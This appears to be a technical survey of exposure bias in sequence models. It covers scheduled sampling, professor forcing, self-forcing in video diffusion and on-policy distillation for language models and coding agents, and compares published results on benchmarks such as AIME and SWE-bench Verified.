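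When the model also receives an input such as an image or a recording, each term in the calculation depends on that input too. If a recording shows whether the speaker said "aa" or "bb", the model can get the second letter right without using the first. The objection therefore matters most when the prefix contains information that the model can't get from anywhere else.

Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested the claim on translation, where the model can always look back at the source sentence. They traced how much each prediction depended on the source and how much on the translation so far, and found that scheduled sampling shifted the balance towards the source. They also compared translation quality when the model continued its own prefix and when it received the correct one. These are BLEU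 scores for a transformer translating German into English:

| Training | Own prefix | Correct prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Scheduled sampling | 34.7 | 29.8 |

Scheduled sampling scored about half a point higher than teacher forcing in normal use, but about six points lower when the prefix was correct. The model still used its prefix, since otherwise it would have scored the same in both cases, but it had become worse at using a correct one. Korakakis and Vlachos call this forgetting. When they penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for correct prefixes, the score in normal use rose to 35.2. They also consider some neglect of the prefix useful in translation, because the prefix may contain errors and the source is always correct.

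### What the label should be after a wrong token

DAgger also trains a learner on states the learner reached itself, but an expert supplies the action to take in each state. Scheduled sampling has no expert, and Ranzato and colleagues point out that its target at step k is the k-th reference token regardless of which tokens the model was given before it.

Suppose the reference text is "She took the car and parked it outside", and the model picks "bus" instead of "car". The following labels are still "and parked it outside", so the model learns to write that she took the bus and parked it. The word "bus" wasn't a mistake, and an expert who read "She took the bus" might continue with "into town", but training penalizes the model for that continuation.

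Labels can also be misaligned. If the reference is "She went for a walk" and the model writes "out" after "went", an expert would continue with "for", but the label is "a" because the extra word has put the model one step behind the reference.

The reference label is right when something outside the prefix determines the answer at each position. In speech, the label for a slice of audio depends on the sound in that slice, regardless of how the model labeled the previous one. The same was true of the handwriting test in the original DAgger experiments, where each letter had its own image. In such tasks, an expert would give the reference label, so scheduled sampling is close to DAgger.

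*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) uses scheduled sampling to train a fast substitute for a nuclear accident simulation. The model predicts the next physical state from the last few. During training, its own prediction replaces the most recent state in the input with a probability that rises to 50%, and the loss compares its output with the true next state. The true next state is a reasonable target because the earlier states in the input remain correct and the prediction is usually close to the state it replaces.

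Arithmetic falls between these cases. If the model writes that 2 oranges at $3 cost $5, the reference labels still train it to add 8 + 6 and reach the right total of $14. This training could teach a model to ignore a wrong intermediate value when it can recompute the right one. It would not teach the model to write "Wait" and correct the value, because the reference solution contains no correction.

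### Professor forcing

Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, tried to avoid the label problem. The model trains with ordinary log loss on reference prefixes, and it also generates text freely. A second network, the *discriminator*, is trained to classify whether the model was reading reference text or its own, based on the model's internal activations. The model trains to make its activations in the two cases indistinguishable. The method needs no label for the token that should follow a self-written prefix, because it compares whole patterns of behaviour.

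The gains on text were small. When the model predicted English one character at a time, its loss fell from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, but training took three times as long. When it predicted whole words, there was no difference. Lamb and colleagues suggest that long-range dependencies matter more at the character level. *Mitigating exposure bias in large language model distillation* (Pozzi, Incremona and colleagues, 2025) adds that training against a discriminator is often unstable.

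### Transformers and large language models

Scheduled sampling added almost no training time for a recurrent network, which has to read tokens in order anyway. With scheduled sampling, a transformer loses its speed advantage, because it can process a sequence all at once only if every token is known in advance. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues, 2019) reports that a transformer with only about a million parameters trained at 47 steps per second with teacher forcing and 0.13 with the original form of scheduled sampling.

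A shortcut is to run the model twice. The first pass reads the reference text and predicts every token in parallel. The second pass trains on the same text with some tokens replaced by those predictions. Mihaylova and Martins (2019) used this for translation in *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers*. Their best variants, which fed in blends of several likely words, scored about the same as teacher forcing from German to English (29.6 BLEU) and up to 1.4 points higher from Japanese to English. Feeding in only the most probable word cut the German-to-English score to 20.6.

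Duckworth and colleagues used the same shortcut with sampled words, which made training about 25% slower than teacher forcing. The method improved dialogue slightly and image generation clearly. On summarisation, it helped a model with 60 million parameters, but a model with 210 million produced slightly worse summaries than with teacher forcing when using the usual search for the most probable text. Translation with a model of that size didn't improve either (28.6 against 28.7).

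The shortcut also changes the training input. In the first pass, the model makes every prediction from a correct prefix, so the mixed input contains isolated errors instead of errors that led to further errors. More passes bring the input closer to text the model would write on its own, but each pass adds computation.

These results suggest why developers of large language models rarely use scheduled sampling. It slows training, and its benefits were small or absent in the largest text models tested. Those models were tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about larger ones. The label problem is a stronger reason. Language models often write open-ended text, where many continuations are valid and each choice limits later ones, so the reference token is often wrong once the prefix has changed.

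When a model trains on its own text, another model can provide a better target. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a model writes a continuation of a passage during pretraining, and an existing teacher model judges the quality of that continuation. The original continuation is a point of comparison, and the model being trained doesn't have to reproduce it.

### Video: judging the whole clip or playing it backwards

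Training on a model's own output has worked much better in video. Many video generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it over several steps. An autoregressive version generates a few frames at a time, conditioning each batch on the frames before it. Small errors accumulate, and colours typically become more and more saturated. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) still describes teacher forcing as the standard training stage for these models.

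*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a second stage in which the model generates whole clips from its own frames. The generated frames have no labels. One version of the loss uses two other networks, a large pretrained video model that represents realistic video and a smaller one trained on the new model's clips. The difference between their estimates gives the direction in which to change each clip to make it more realistic.

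Huang and colleagues compared this with training on reference frames, using an automatic quality score out of 100. The second and third rows use the same loss, so the difference in their scores comes from whether the model was given its own frames or reference frames during training.

| Training | Three frames at a time | One frame at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Reference frames, ordinary loss | 83.6 | 80.3 |
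| Reference frames, whole-clip loss | 82.3 | 78.1 |
| Own frames, whole-clip loss | 84.3 | 84.3 |

Generating video one frame at a time takes more steps, which gives errors more chances to build up. With this setup, the models trained on reference frames lost three to four points, while Self Forcing lost almost nothing. Self Forcing training took about an hour and a half on 64 high-end graphics processors, because the model had already learned to make video and needs only four denoising steps per frame. *Solaris* (2026) later used the method in a model that generates multiplayer Minecraft video.

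Self Forcing's video quality still declined in clips much longer than those in training. To save memory, it also treats earlier frames as fixed when it trains on later ones, a limit that *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) aims to remove. *Trajectory Forcing* cites colour shifts and blurring in models trained on their own frames, so exposure bias is not the only cause of decline.

*BAgger* (Po, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gets labels without a teacher. A video model starts from real frames and continues them until the picture has degraded. The researchers then reverse the clip, so that it begins with bad frames and ends with good ones, and add "in reverse" to its description. The reversed clip shows the model how to recover from its own errors. As in DAgger, the researchers add these clips to the original data, retrain and repeat.

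Drift in 50-second videos, measured as the drop in image quality from the first fifth of a video to its average, was 7.3 points before the procedure, 11.8 after one round, 5.9 after two and 3.6 after three. The first round increased drift because the model overcorrected and produced washed-out colours. In a separate comparison, the final model scored above Self Forcing on motion (88 against 74) but below it on the quality of individual frames (59 against 65).

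The method depends on reversed video still being plausible, as when a person walking backwards looks odd but possible. A paragraph with its words reversed is useless as an example of how to repair a mistake.

### Images and diffusion language models

Errors can also build up within a single image, because each denoising step works on the result of the one before. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, train a model to correct them. They mix a real image z₀ with noise, let the model take one denoising step, and add some of the same noise back. If z is the result and σ is the share of noise in it, the target is

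v = (z − z₀) / σ

Subtracting σ times the target v from the mixture z gives exactly the real image. Suppose a pixel has an image value of 2 and a noise value of 10, and σ is 0.5. The ideal mixture is 6 and the target is 8, and 6 − 0.5 × 8 is 2. If the model's step has moved the mixture to 6.4, the target becomes 8.8, and 6.4 − 0.5 × 8.8 is also 2.

The original image is still the right target because the model has taken only one step away from the correct path. After many steps, the model might be producing a different image that fits the description equally well, and training it to return to the original would repeat the error with the parked bus.

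Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.78 after SOAR training on a test of whether images contain what the prompt describes, compared with 0.70 after ordinary training on the same images. Its accuracy at rendering text was 0.67 with SOAR and 0.64 with ordinary training. Both methods ran for 10,000 iterations, but each SOAR iteration does more computation, which could account for part of the gain.

Diffusion language models apply a similar process to text. They start with every position masked and fill in some words at each step, so an early wrong word affects later ones. *MemDLM* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) simulates part of this process in training. Before each update, the model trains a small set of temporary weights by restoring a passage in two stages. On a test of tracking variables through about 8,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 79% to 95%, even without the temporary weights at test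 time.

This result measures how well the model finds information in long texts, not whether it recovers from mistakes. Every visible word in MemDLM's training passages comes from the reference text, so the model's own wrong words never appear in its input and the reference words remain valid targets. If training filled in "bus" where the text had "car", the word "parked" would be as wrong a target as it is in scheduled sampling.

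## On-policy distillation: a teacher's targets on the student's own text

Scheduled sampling goes wrong on open-ended text because the reference is no longer a sensible target once the model has changed the prefix. *On-policy distillation* instead takes its targets from a stronger teacher model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given what the student model has written. This is close to DAgger, with the teacher as the expert.

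### The method step by step

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, sampling each token from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads the answer and gives its next-token probabilities at every prefix. It writes nothing itself, so a transformer can do this in a single pass.
3. Software computes the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities at each prefix.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the student's weights to lower the divergence. The teacher's weights stay fixed.
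5. The student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

With p_S for the student's probabilities and p_T for the teacher's, the usual loss is

loss = average over the student's answers of Σₜ KL(p_S(· | prefix t) ‖ p_T(· | prefix t))

DAgger keeps the data from all earlier rounds, while on-policy distillation usually trains on each batch of answers once and then discards it.

The gradient in step 4 treats the student's text as fixed, so each token is penalized only for the disagreement at its own position, not for later disagreements it causes. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why developers accept this. If each token's penalty also included every later disagreement, the upper bound on the variance of the training signal would grow with H⁴ instead of H². But ignoring later disagreements brings back a weakness of DAgger, which treats harmless and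 ruinous errors alike.

### Forward and reverse KL

*Forward KL* weights each token by the teacher's probability, and *reverse KL* weights it by the student's. Suppose the prefix is "She went for a", and two students differ from the teacher as follows.

| | "walk" | "run" | "banana" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | | |
| Student A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
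| Student B | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1.29 | 0.60 |

Student A has the lower forward KL, because student B hardly ever writes "run", which the teacher writes half the time. Student B has the lower reverse KL, because student A writes "banana" one time in five. A small student that can't match the teacher everywhere will therefore tend to cover all the teacher's options under forward KL, even if it also writes some nonsense, and to keep to fewer, safer options under reverse KL. Reverse KL, which the loss above uses, seems better suited to long answers, where one wrong word like "banana" can spoil the rest. Either direction can be computed on text the student wrote.

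Many developers use a cheaper version that looks only at the token the student picked:

score = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

For student A, "banana" scores ln(0.001/0.2) = −5.3 and "walk" scores ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The average score, weighted by student A's own token probabilities, is −0.88, which is minus the reverse KL.

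Reverse KL is weak at teaching a student something it almost never does, such as correcting itself. Suppose that after an arithmetic slip the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 70% and "Total" 30%, while the student gives them 0.1% and 99.9%. If only the token the student picks is scored, the student gets a positive score for "Wait" only in the one case in 1,000 where it picks that word. Computing reverse KL over all tokens hardly helps, because the gradient still weights each token by the student's probability. Forward KL's gradient on the student's raw score for "Wait" (the number from which it computes the probability) is about 90 times as large as reverse KL's.

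Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, saw this in real training runs, where the student's very low token probabilities barely changed. They switched to forward KL at prefixes where the student gave too little probability to the tokens the teacher favoured. This raised average maths accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the one-token version across three sizes of Qwen3 model.

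### Origins and current use

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) set out the general method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, which lets the developer choose the divergence and the share of student-written text. With small T5 models as students, its gains in summarisation, translation and school maths were roughly 1.7 to 2.1 times those of earlier distillation methods. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024) minimised reverse KL and measured exposure bias as Arora and colleagues had done. Their students accumulated much less extra error than conventionally distilled ones, especially in answers longer than 150 tokens.

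The method became popular with developers in 2025, largely because it takes little compute. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that an 8-billion-parameter model reached 74.4% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours. In *On-Policy Distillation*, Lu and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) then raised another 8-billion-parameter student's score on the same problems from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps.

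*Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Zhipu, NVIDIA and Thinking Machines as users of on-policy distillation. Zhang and colleagues also name DeepSeek, for its V4 model, and *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) names Moonshot AI, for Kimi K3.

### The teacher's predictions after a student's error

DAgger needs an expert who can continue well from a mistake. A teacher model may not be able to, because it is a text predictor too. If the student has written "2 oranges × $3 = $5" and the teacher favours adding the 5, training makes the student match the teacher more closely but no more likely to reach the correct total of $14. NAIL would not prevent this, since it deals only with random noise in a teacher.

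In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by comparing each model's next-token predictions on student-written text with its predictions on teacher-written text. They used two large teachers, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, and a 4-billion-parameter student. The difference grew with length for both the teachers and the student. This is weak evidence that the teachers' targets are bad, because two sound solutions worded differently can also have different next tokens at the same position.

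The same researchers found that the student gave its own tokens higher probabilities than the teacher did, and concluded that the teacher's feedback mostly suppresses what the student writes. But the student's log probabilities must be higher on average whenever the two models differ, because the average gap is the reverse KL, which can't be negative.

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this more directly by cutting off Qwen3 models' attempts at maths problems at different points and having a teacher continue them. The further a wrong attempt had gone, the less often the teacher reached the right answer. Along correct attempts, its accuracy stayed level or rose. The teacher was the same model as the student but had a reference solution in its prompt, so even with the correct working available, it did not reliably recover from a long wrong attempt.

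*Meet Students Where They Are* gives figures for ordinary teachers, averaged over five sets of competition problems. These figures cover both right and wrong attempts.

| Share of the student's attempt already written | Qwen3-4B as teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 46.6% |
| 25% | 32.8% | 40.3% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 36.5% |
| *Student working alone* | *12.5%* | *29.6%* |

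Qwen3-4B's accuracy falls by 32 points when it has to continue from halfway through its student's attempt at a problem. Most of that drop comes from the first quarter of the attempt, which suggests that errors are not the only cause. The student is a base model with no training as an assistant, and the teacher may carry on in its less careful style. Accuracy at finishing problems also doesn't measure exactly what distillation uses, because a teacher can give the right next token and still fail to finish the problem.

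The teacher's predictions often favour a change of direction. In *Pass the Baton*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for prefixes where the teacher's most probable next token was a word such as "But" or "Wait" and none of the student's five most probable tokens was. On 128 maths problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter student was right 27.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 35.0% when the teacher supplied only that word at each such point, which amounted to 0.35% of the tokens, and to 42.0% when the teacher also wrote the next three paragraphs.

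When the teacher skipped some of these points and took over later, accuracy was only 34.0% or 29.5%. Skipping points probably also reduced the number of takeovers, so lateness may not explain the whole difference. But the result agrees with the finishing experiments, in which a teacher was more successful at continuing from a short wrong prefix than from a long one.

Repetition loops are an extreme case. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a loop where the teacher also assigns high probabilities to the repeated tokens, so the training signal does almost nothing to correct the student. Zhang and colleagues call this *spurious agreement*. In their runs, it resulted from a mismatch over the token that ends an answer.

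### Training on problems the student often fails

If teachers give poor targets after errors, distillation should work badly when most of the student's text is wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correcting or Continuing?*, using Qwen3-1.7B as the student and, in most runs, Qwen3-4B as the teacher. From 8,000 candidate maths problems, they selected 1,034 that the student solved at most 75% of the time, and trained on 904 of them.

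They tried eight configurations, which differed in the direction of the KL divergence, the training software and the part of the model they trained. Some trained all the student's weights, while others trained only a small add-on that altered the student's input or internal activations. None improved the student. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy fell by about 7 to 13 points in the five main configurations, while the KL from the teacher kept decreasing during training.

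If each configuration were equally likely to help or harm, the chance that all eight would help or all eight would harm is 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.0078. This *sign test* assumes that the eight results are independent, but most of them come from the same 30 problems. One of the eight used reinforcement learning without a teacher and another imitated reference solutions, so only six used on-policy distillation. For those six, the same calculation gives 0.031.

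The sizes of the declines are even less certain. One problem is worth 3.3 points. Three runs that differed only in their random seeds changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points. The untrained student scored 46.7% in one evaluation and 40.0% in two others. When Yang and colleagues retested two of the trained students on AIME 2025, each solved one more problem than the untrained student had.

To check their software, they distilled a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 0.5 billion, using grade-school maths problems. Accuracy on 1,319 test problems rose from 43.6% to 48.2%, a gain unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00095). So the software works, but this student was smaller than Qwen3-1.7B and came from an older model family, and its training and test problems were easier. To find out whether hard problems caused the decline, they would have to train the same Qwen3-1.7B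 on problems it usually solves.

Wrong prefixes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the run where the student imitated reference solutions, every prefix was correct, and accuracy still fell by 11.7 points. The student had already been trained extensively and solved about 90% of an unselected sample of the problems, so any further training on a small, unusual set may have damaged it. The selected problems also included some that the student could solve three times out of four.

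The experiment shows that a falling KL divergence does not prove progress. It gives weaker support to the claim that distilling on wrong attempts reinforces errors, because the researchers did not measure what the teacher predicted after specific mistakes.

### When the student stops approaching the teacher

*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a different failure, in which the divergence itself stops falling. It compares five teachers larger than their students with two made by training the student further with reinforcement learning. After 200 updates, the loss had fallen by an average of 25% with the larger teachers and 96% with the other two. Students closed 13% to 48% of the accuracy gap to the larger teachers, and 71% and 77% of the gap to the other two.

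Unreliable targets can't easily explain this, since a student could in principle learn to match bad targets as well as good ones. The larger teachers also started further from the student, but that doesn't fully explain it either. In the programming runs, the initial KL was 0.136 for the larger teacher and 0.120 for the other, yet the loss fell by at most 40% with the larger teacher and by over 99% with the other. Zhao and colleagues prove that training succeeds, under certain conditions, when the teacher's weights are close enough to the student's. They do not know why the signal fades with other teachers.

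### Four kinds of repair

Researchers have proposed many changes to the method. The table gives average accuracy on maths problems, and the third row also includes some programming tasks. Test sets and teachers differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row, except that the first and last rows share a set-up and can be compared with each other.

| Change | Source | Student | Standard method | With the change |
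|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the first 4,096 tokens only | Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 41.2% | 45.5% |
| Stop where the teacher's preferences go flat | Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 36.8% | 40.1% |
| Give early tokens more weight | Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* | Qwen3-4B | 55.3% | 57.1% |
| Compare several likely tokens | Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.4% | 41.7% |
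| Adapt the teacher to student prefixes | *Meet Students Where They Are* | Qwen3-4B-Base | 31.5% | 35.3% |
| Hand over to the teacher midway | Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 41.2% | 47.0% |

All of these are final accuracies, which rise in the same way whether a student makes fewer errors or repairs more of them.

Xie and colleagues trained a student on only the first 30% of each answer, and it did about as well as one trained on whole answers. A student trained on only the last 30% learned almost nothing. One possible reason is that the teacher's targets are unreliable late in the text. Another is that early tokens shape everything after them, so improving them would matter more even with a perfect teacher.

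Wang, Luo and colleagues partly separated these explanations. They used correct attempts in full, with forward KL, and only the first 100 tokens of wrong attempts, with reverse KL. This raised the average for a 4-billion-parameter student from 62.6% to 64.9%. Cutting the correct attempts at 100 tokens too made the results worse, so late tokens are still useful when the attempt is going well. Liu and colleagues instead stopped where the teacher no longer clearly preferred one of the student's likely tokens to the next best, which worked better than stopping at random points.

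Truncation removes bad training targets but doesn't replace them with good ones. The student isn't trained on what to write deep inside a wrong solution, so any benefit has to come mainly from going wrong less often.

**Matching several likely tokens.** The one-token score is noisy and can penalize a student for trivial reasons. For example, if the two models split the same marker into different tokens, the teacher may give a very low probability to text it would have written itself. Fu and colleagues instead compare the two models' probabilities over the teacher's most likely tokens. But most of the gain in the table came from ignoring the troublesome markers, which raised accuracy from 36.4% to 40.7% with the one-token score still in use.

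Comparing more tokens at each position measures the teacher's probabilities more precisely, but it can't correct them if they are wrong. It also didn't prevent stalling. Zhao and colleagues used the student's 16 most likely tokens in their main runs, and in one setting they found much the same behaviour with the full vocabulary.

**Adapting the teacher.** *Meet Students Where They Are* deals most directly with the assumption inherited from DAgger. Before distillation, the developer cuts the student's attempts at random points, has the teacher continue them, and uses reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. After this training, the teacher, Qwen3-4B, solved 49.9% of problems from half-written attempts, up from 28.9%, and 47.7% when 90% of the attempt was already written, up from 22.4%. It became a better teacher even though its accuracy when starting from scratch fell from 61.0%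 to 54.4%.

The same amount of reinforcement learning on whole problems raised the student's average by 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for training on student prefixes. With the DeepSeek teacher, the gains were closer, at 2.2 and 3.0 points. A third pairing gained 0.8 points, too little to trust without repeated runs. The method also needs problems with checkable answers. Where those exist, a developer could instead use the extra computation for reinforcement learning on the student, but the experiments did not compare the two approaches.

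**Handing over midway.** Xu and colleagues turned their takeover experiment into a training method that combines truncation with an example of recovery. When the teacher would change direction and the student would not, the teacher writes a corrective word and three more paragraphs, and then the student resumes. The answer ends after a second takeover, and the student trains on the whole mixed text. In a version with one takeover, accuracy was 43.5% when the answer ended at that point without any text from the teacher, and 46.3% when the teacher's paragraphs were added, compared with 41.2% for the standard method. Truncation therefore accounts for close to half of the improvement. Allowing four takeovers instead of two lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 44.0%.

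The teacher still has to read the student's mistake before correcting it. Wang, Yan and colleagues avoid this by going back to the last step to which the teacher gave a high probability and having the teacher continue from there. They then train the student on a text made up of its own steps, including the wrong ones, a word such as "However", and the teacher's continuation. In the oranges example, the teacher would see only "4 apples × $2 = $8" and write the rest correctly, and the student would learn to produce that correct text after its own wrong "$5".

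In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, this did about as well as the several-token method of Fu and colleagues, scoring 33.8% against 32.9% on AIME 2024 and 79.0% against 79.2% on an easier set. It needs less memory because training doesn't require comparing the two models token by token. For a 4-billion-parameter student, leaving the wrong steps out of the training text lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 34.2% to 32.1%, a difference of five correct answers in 240 attempts (eight at each of 30 problems).

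## Trials of on-policy training against well-tuned training on demonstrations

Training on demonstrations is simpler than on-policy training and takes fewer resources. Foster and colleagues proved that its results need not get worse on longer tasks when the learner can represent the expert. A fair trial therefore requires equal care in preparing both methods, including discarding failed demonstrations and choosing a suitable learning rate for each.

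The best evidence for on-policy training comes from agents that fix bugs. For each of its 500 problems, SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real bug report and the program's code, then runs tests on the patch the agent submits. A run can take 80 turns, and a wrong guess about which file contains the bug affects every later turn. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*). These faults affect all models trained from the same starting point, so differences between training methods are more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

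### An expert who takes over from the student

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, let the student work on a bug until a random turn between 0 and 30, when a stronger model, the expert, takes over and finishes. The expert receives the student's whole history, rewritten in the expert's format, with no indication that another model wrote the first part. Software then discards runs that fail the tests, and the student trains with ordinary log loss on the expert's turns only.

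In one run, the student spent 29 turns reading the same few files of the program yamllint without finding the bug. The expert took over, finished reading the relevant file, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and fixed it.

DAgger would instead ask the expert for a single action in every state. Lauffer gives two reasons against this in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*: tests can check a finished patch but not a single action, and the expert would have to process a new history at every turn.

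The larger student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had already trained on 2,000 demonstrations by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the effect of further training.

| Further training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 demonstrations | 34.4% |
| 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |

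The reported 13% relative gain is the difference between the second and third rows, or 23 more bugs out of 500. If the two models' results were independent, this difference of 4.6 percentage points would have a standard error of about 3 points. The actual standard error is probably smaller because both models attempted the same bugs, but it doesn't include variation between training runs.

The smaller, 7-billion-parameter student had trained on 5,000 Claude demonstrations, and its expert was an open 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers collected each kind of data in three passes over 4,121 problems and added 1,000 of the Claude demonstrations to every training set. The relative gain over demonstrations was 14%, and the final model fixed 20.8% of the bugs, so the absolute gain was probably 2 or 3 percentage points.

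Both methods train on an expert's actions with the same loss, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most. Corrected runs also contain fewer expert turns than full demonstrations, so extra expert data can't explain the gain. But the expert's turns in a corrected run come later in the task, when an agent is editing and testing code, and these turns may be more useful to a student that has already seen 2,000 full demonstrations. Later takeovers gave slightly better results (32.6% for turns 16 to 30, against 31.0% for turns 0 to 6), which fits either explanation. Training on only the later turns of ordinary demonstrations would help distinguish the two.

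Lauffer and colleagues also found that a run that passes the tests can still be poor training data. Some runs fixed an easy bug despite long loops of reading files. These loops appeared in 8.5% of the smaller student's runs. Training raised that student's score on SWE-bench Lite, another version of the benchmark, from 13.3% to 17% when the researchers removed the loops, but lowered it to 11% when they left them in. Training the larger student on its own turns as well as the expert's removed nearly all the benefit, leaving its score at 31.8%.

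It is unclear whether the corrections taught recovery. A GPT-5 judge identified loops as the cause of 54% of the best model's unsubmitted attempts, compared with 50% for the model trained on 3,000 demonstrations.

### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, kept closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the teacher or the student acted. The probability that the teacher acted was 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the remaining three. Whoever acted, the teacher read the full history, including the student's turns, and supplied the action to train on for that turn.

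The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, and the students were Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The scores cover 466 of the benchmark's problems because the other 34 would not run in the researchers' setup.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
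| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The headline gains of 3.9 and 3.6 points are over on-policy distillation. Compared with demonstrations, turn-by-turn mixing gained 4.4 and 6.4 points.

The methods had very different amounts of data. To produce the demonstrations, the teacher tried each of 2,338 tasks once, and only the 684 runs that passed the tests went into training. Turn-by-turn mixing collected 2,560 runs, 512 in each of five rounds, and dropped only those without a valid patch. It could therefore train on up to 3.7 times as many runs, including runs on tasks the teacher had failed.

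In a separate comparison that matched the number of training samples, mixing fixed 26 of 100 bugs and training on demonstrations fixed 19 or 20. The amount of data is therefore less likely to explain the gap, but the demonstrations still covered fewer tasks. Letting the teacher try each task several times would have produced more successful demonstrations.

Li and colleagues also measured the 4B student's KL divergence from the teacher on the student's own runs. During training on demonstrations, it fell from 0.27 to 0.10 per token and then rose to 0.126, whereas with mixing it stayed near 0.10. Distribution shift would produce this rise, but overfitting to a small set of demonstrations could also cause it.

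In this trial, the student took about 28% of turns on average, and even in the later rounds the chance that it would take any given five turns in a row was only 1%. Most training histories therefore stayed fairly close to the teacher's path. This may explain why mixing teacher and student turns did better than on-policy distillation, in which the student takes every turn and a weak one can spend whole runs in states where the teacher can provide little useful guidance.

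### Replaying the teacher's history

An agent that trains on its own runs needs a working environment throughout training, such as a search engine or a program that executes code. In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by reusing recorded teacher runs. The student reads the first few turns of a recording and writes the next turn itself. It then learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on that turn, but the environment never carries out the student's action.

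The method trains mostly on early turns, choosing turn t with probability proportional to 0.6^t, so the first three turns receive at least 78% of the training. Liao and colleagues argue that a recording resembles the student's own behavior less as it gets longer, and that a teacher becomes less reliable when given long histories produced by the student.

The tests used maths problems that the agent could use Python to solve. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a teacher of the same size, average accuracy was 46.1% after training on demonstrations, 55.1% after on-policy distillation and 57.2% after prefix replay. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the figures were 45.0%, 51.0% and 53.7%. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, prefix replay and on-policy distillation were within 0.1 points of each other. Prefix replay was at least four times as fast per run.

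The replayed turns contain none of the student's earlier mistakes. If the advantage of on-policy distillation came mainly from training on mistakes that had built up over several turns, replay should have lost much of it. It lost none, so the advantage probably came from the student's text within a single turn or from some other difference in the training. The learning rate, for example, was 50 times higher for training on demonstrations than for the other two methods.

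### Four published gaps after tuning

In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) repeated this comparison and three others with better baselines. They tuned the learning rates separately and trained on demonstrations that reached a correct result. Open-MOPD combines several specialist teachers in one student, SKD mixes teacher and student tokens within an answer, and TCOD gradually gives the student more of each run. The table shows the lead of ordinary on-policy distillation over training on demonstrations, in percentage points.

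| Comparison | Task | Published lead | Lead after tuning and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | Maths, code and instructions | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | School maths | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | Household tasks in text | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| Liao and colleagues | Maths with Python | 6.0 | 0.1 |

In the last comparison, most of the improvement came from lowering the learning rate to a tenth of the published value, which raised the accuracy of the model trained on unfiltered demonstrations from 47.1% to 54.0%. Filtering added only 0.6 points. In Open-MOPD, switching to filtered teacher runs added 7.0 points. With SKD, filtering lowered the score by 0.8 points, perhaps because it removed every problem the teacher had failed to solve.

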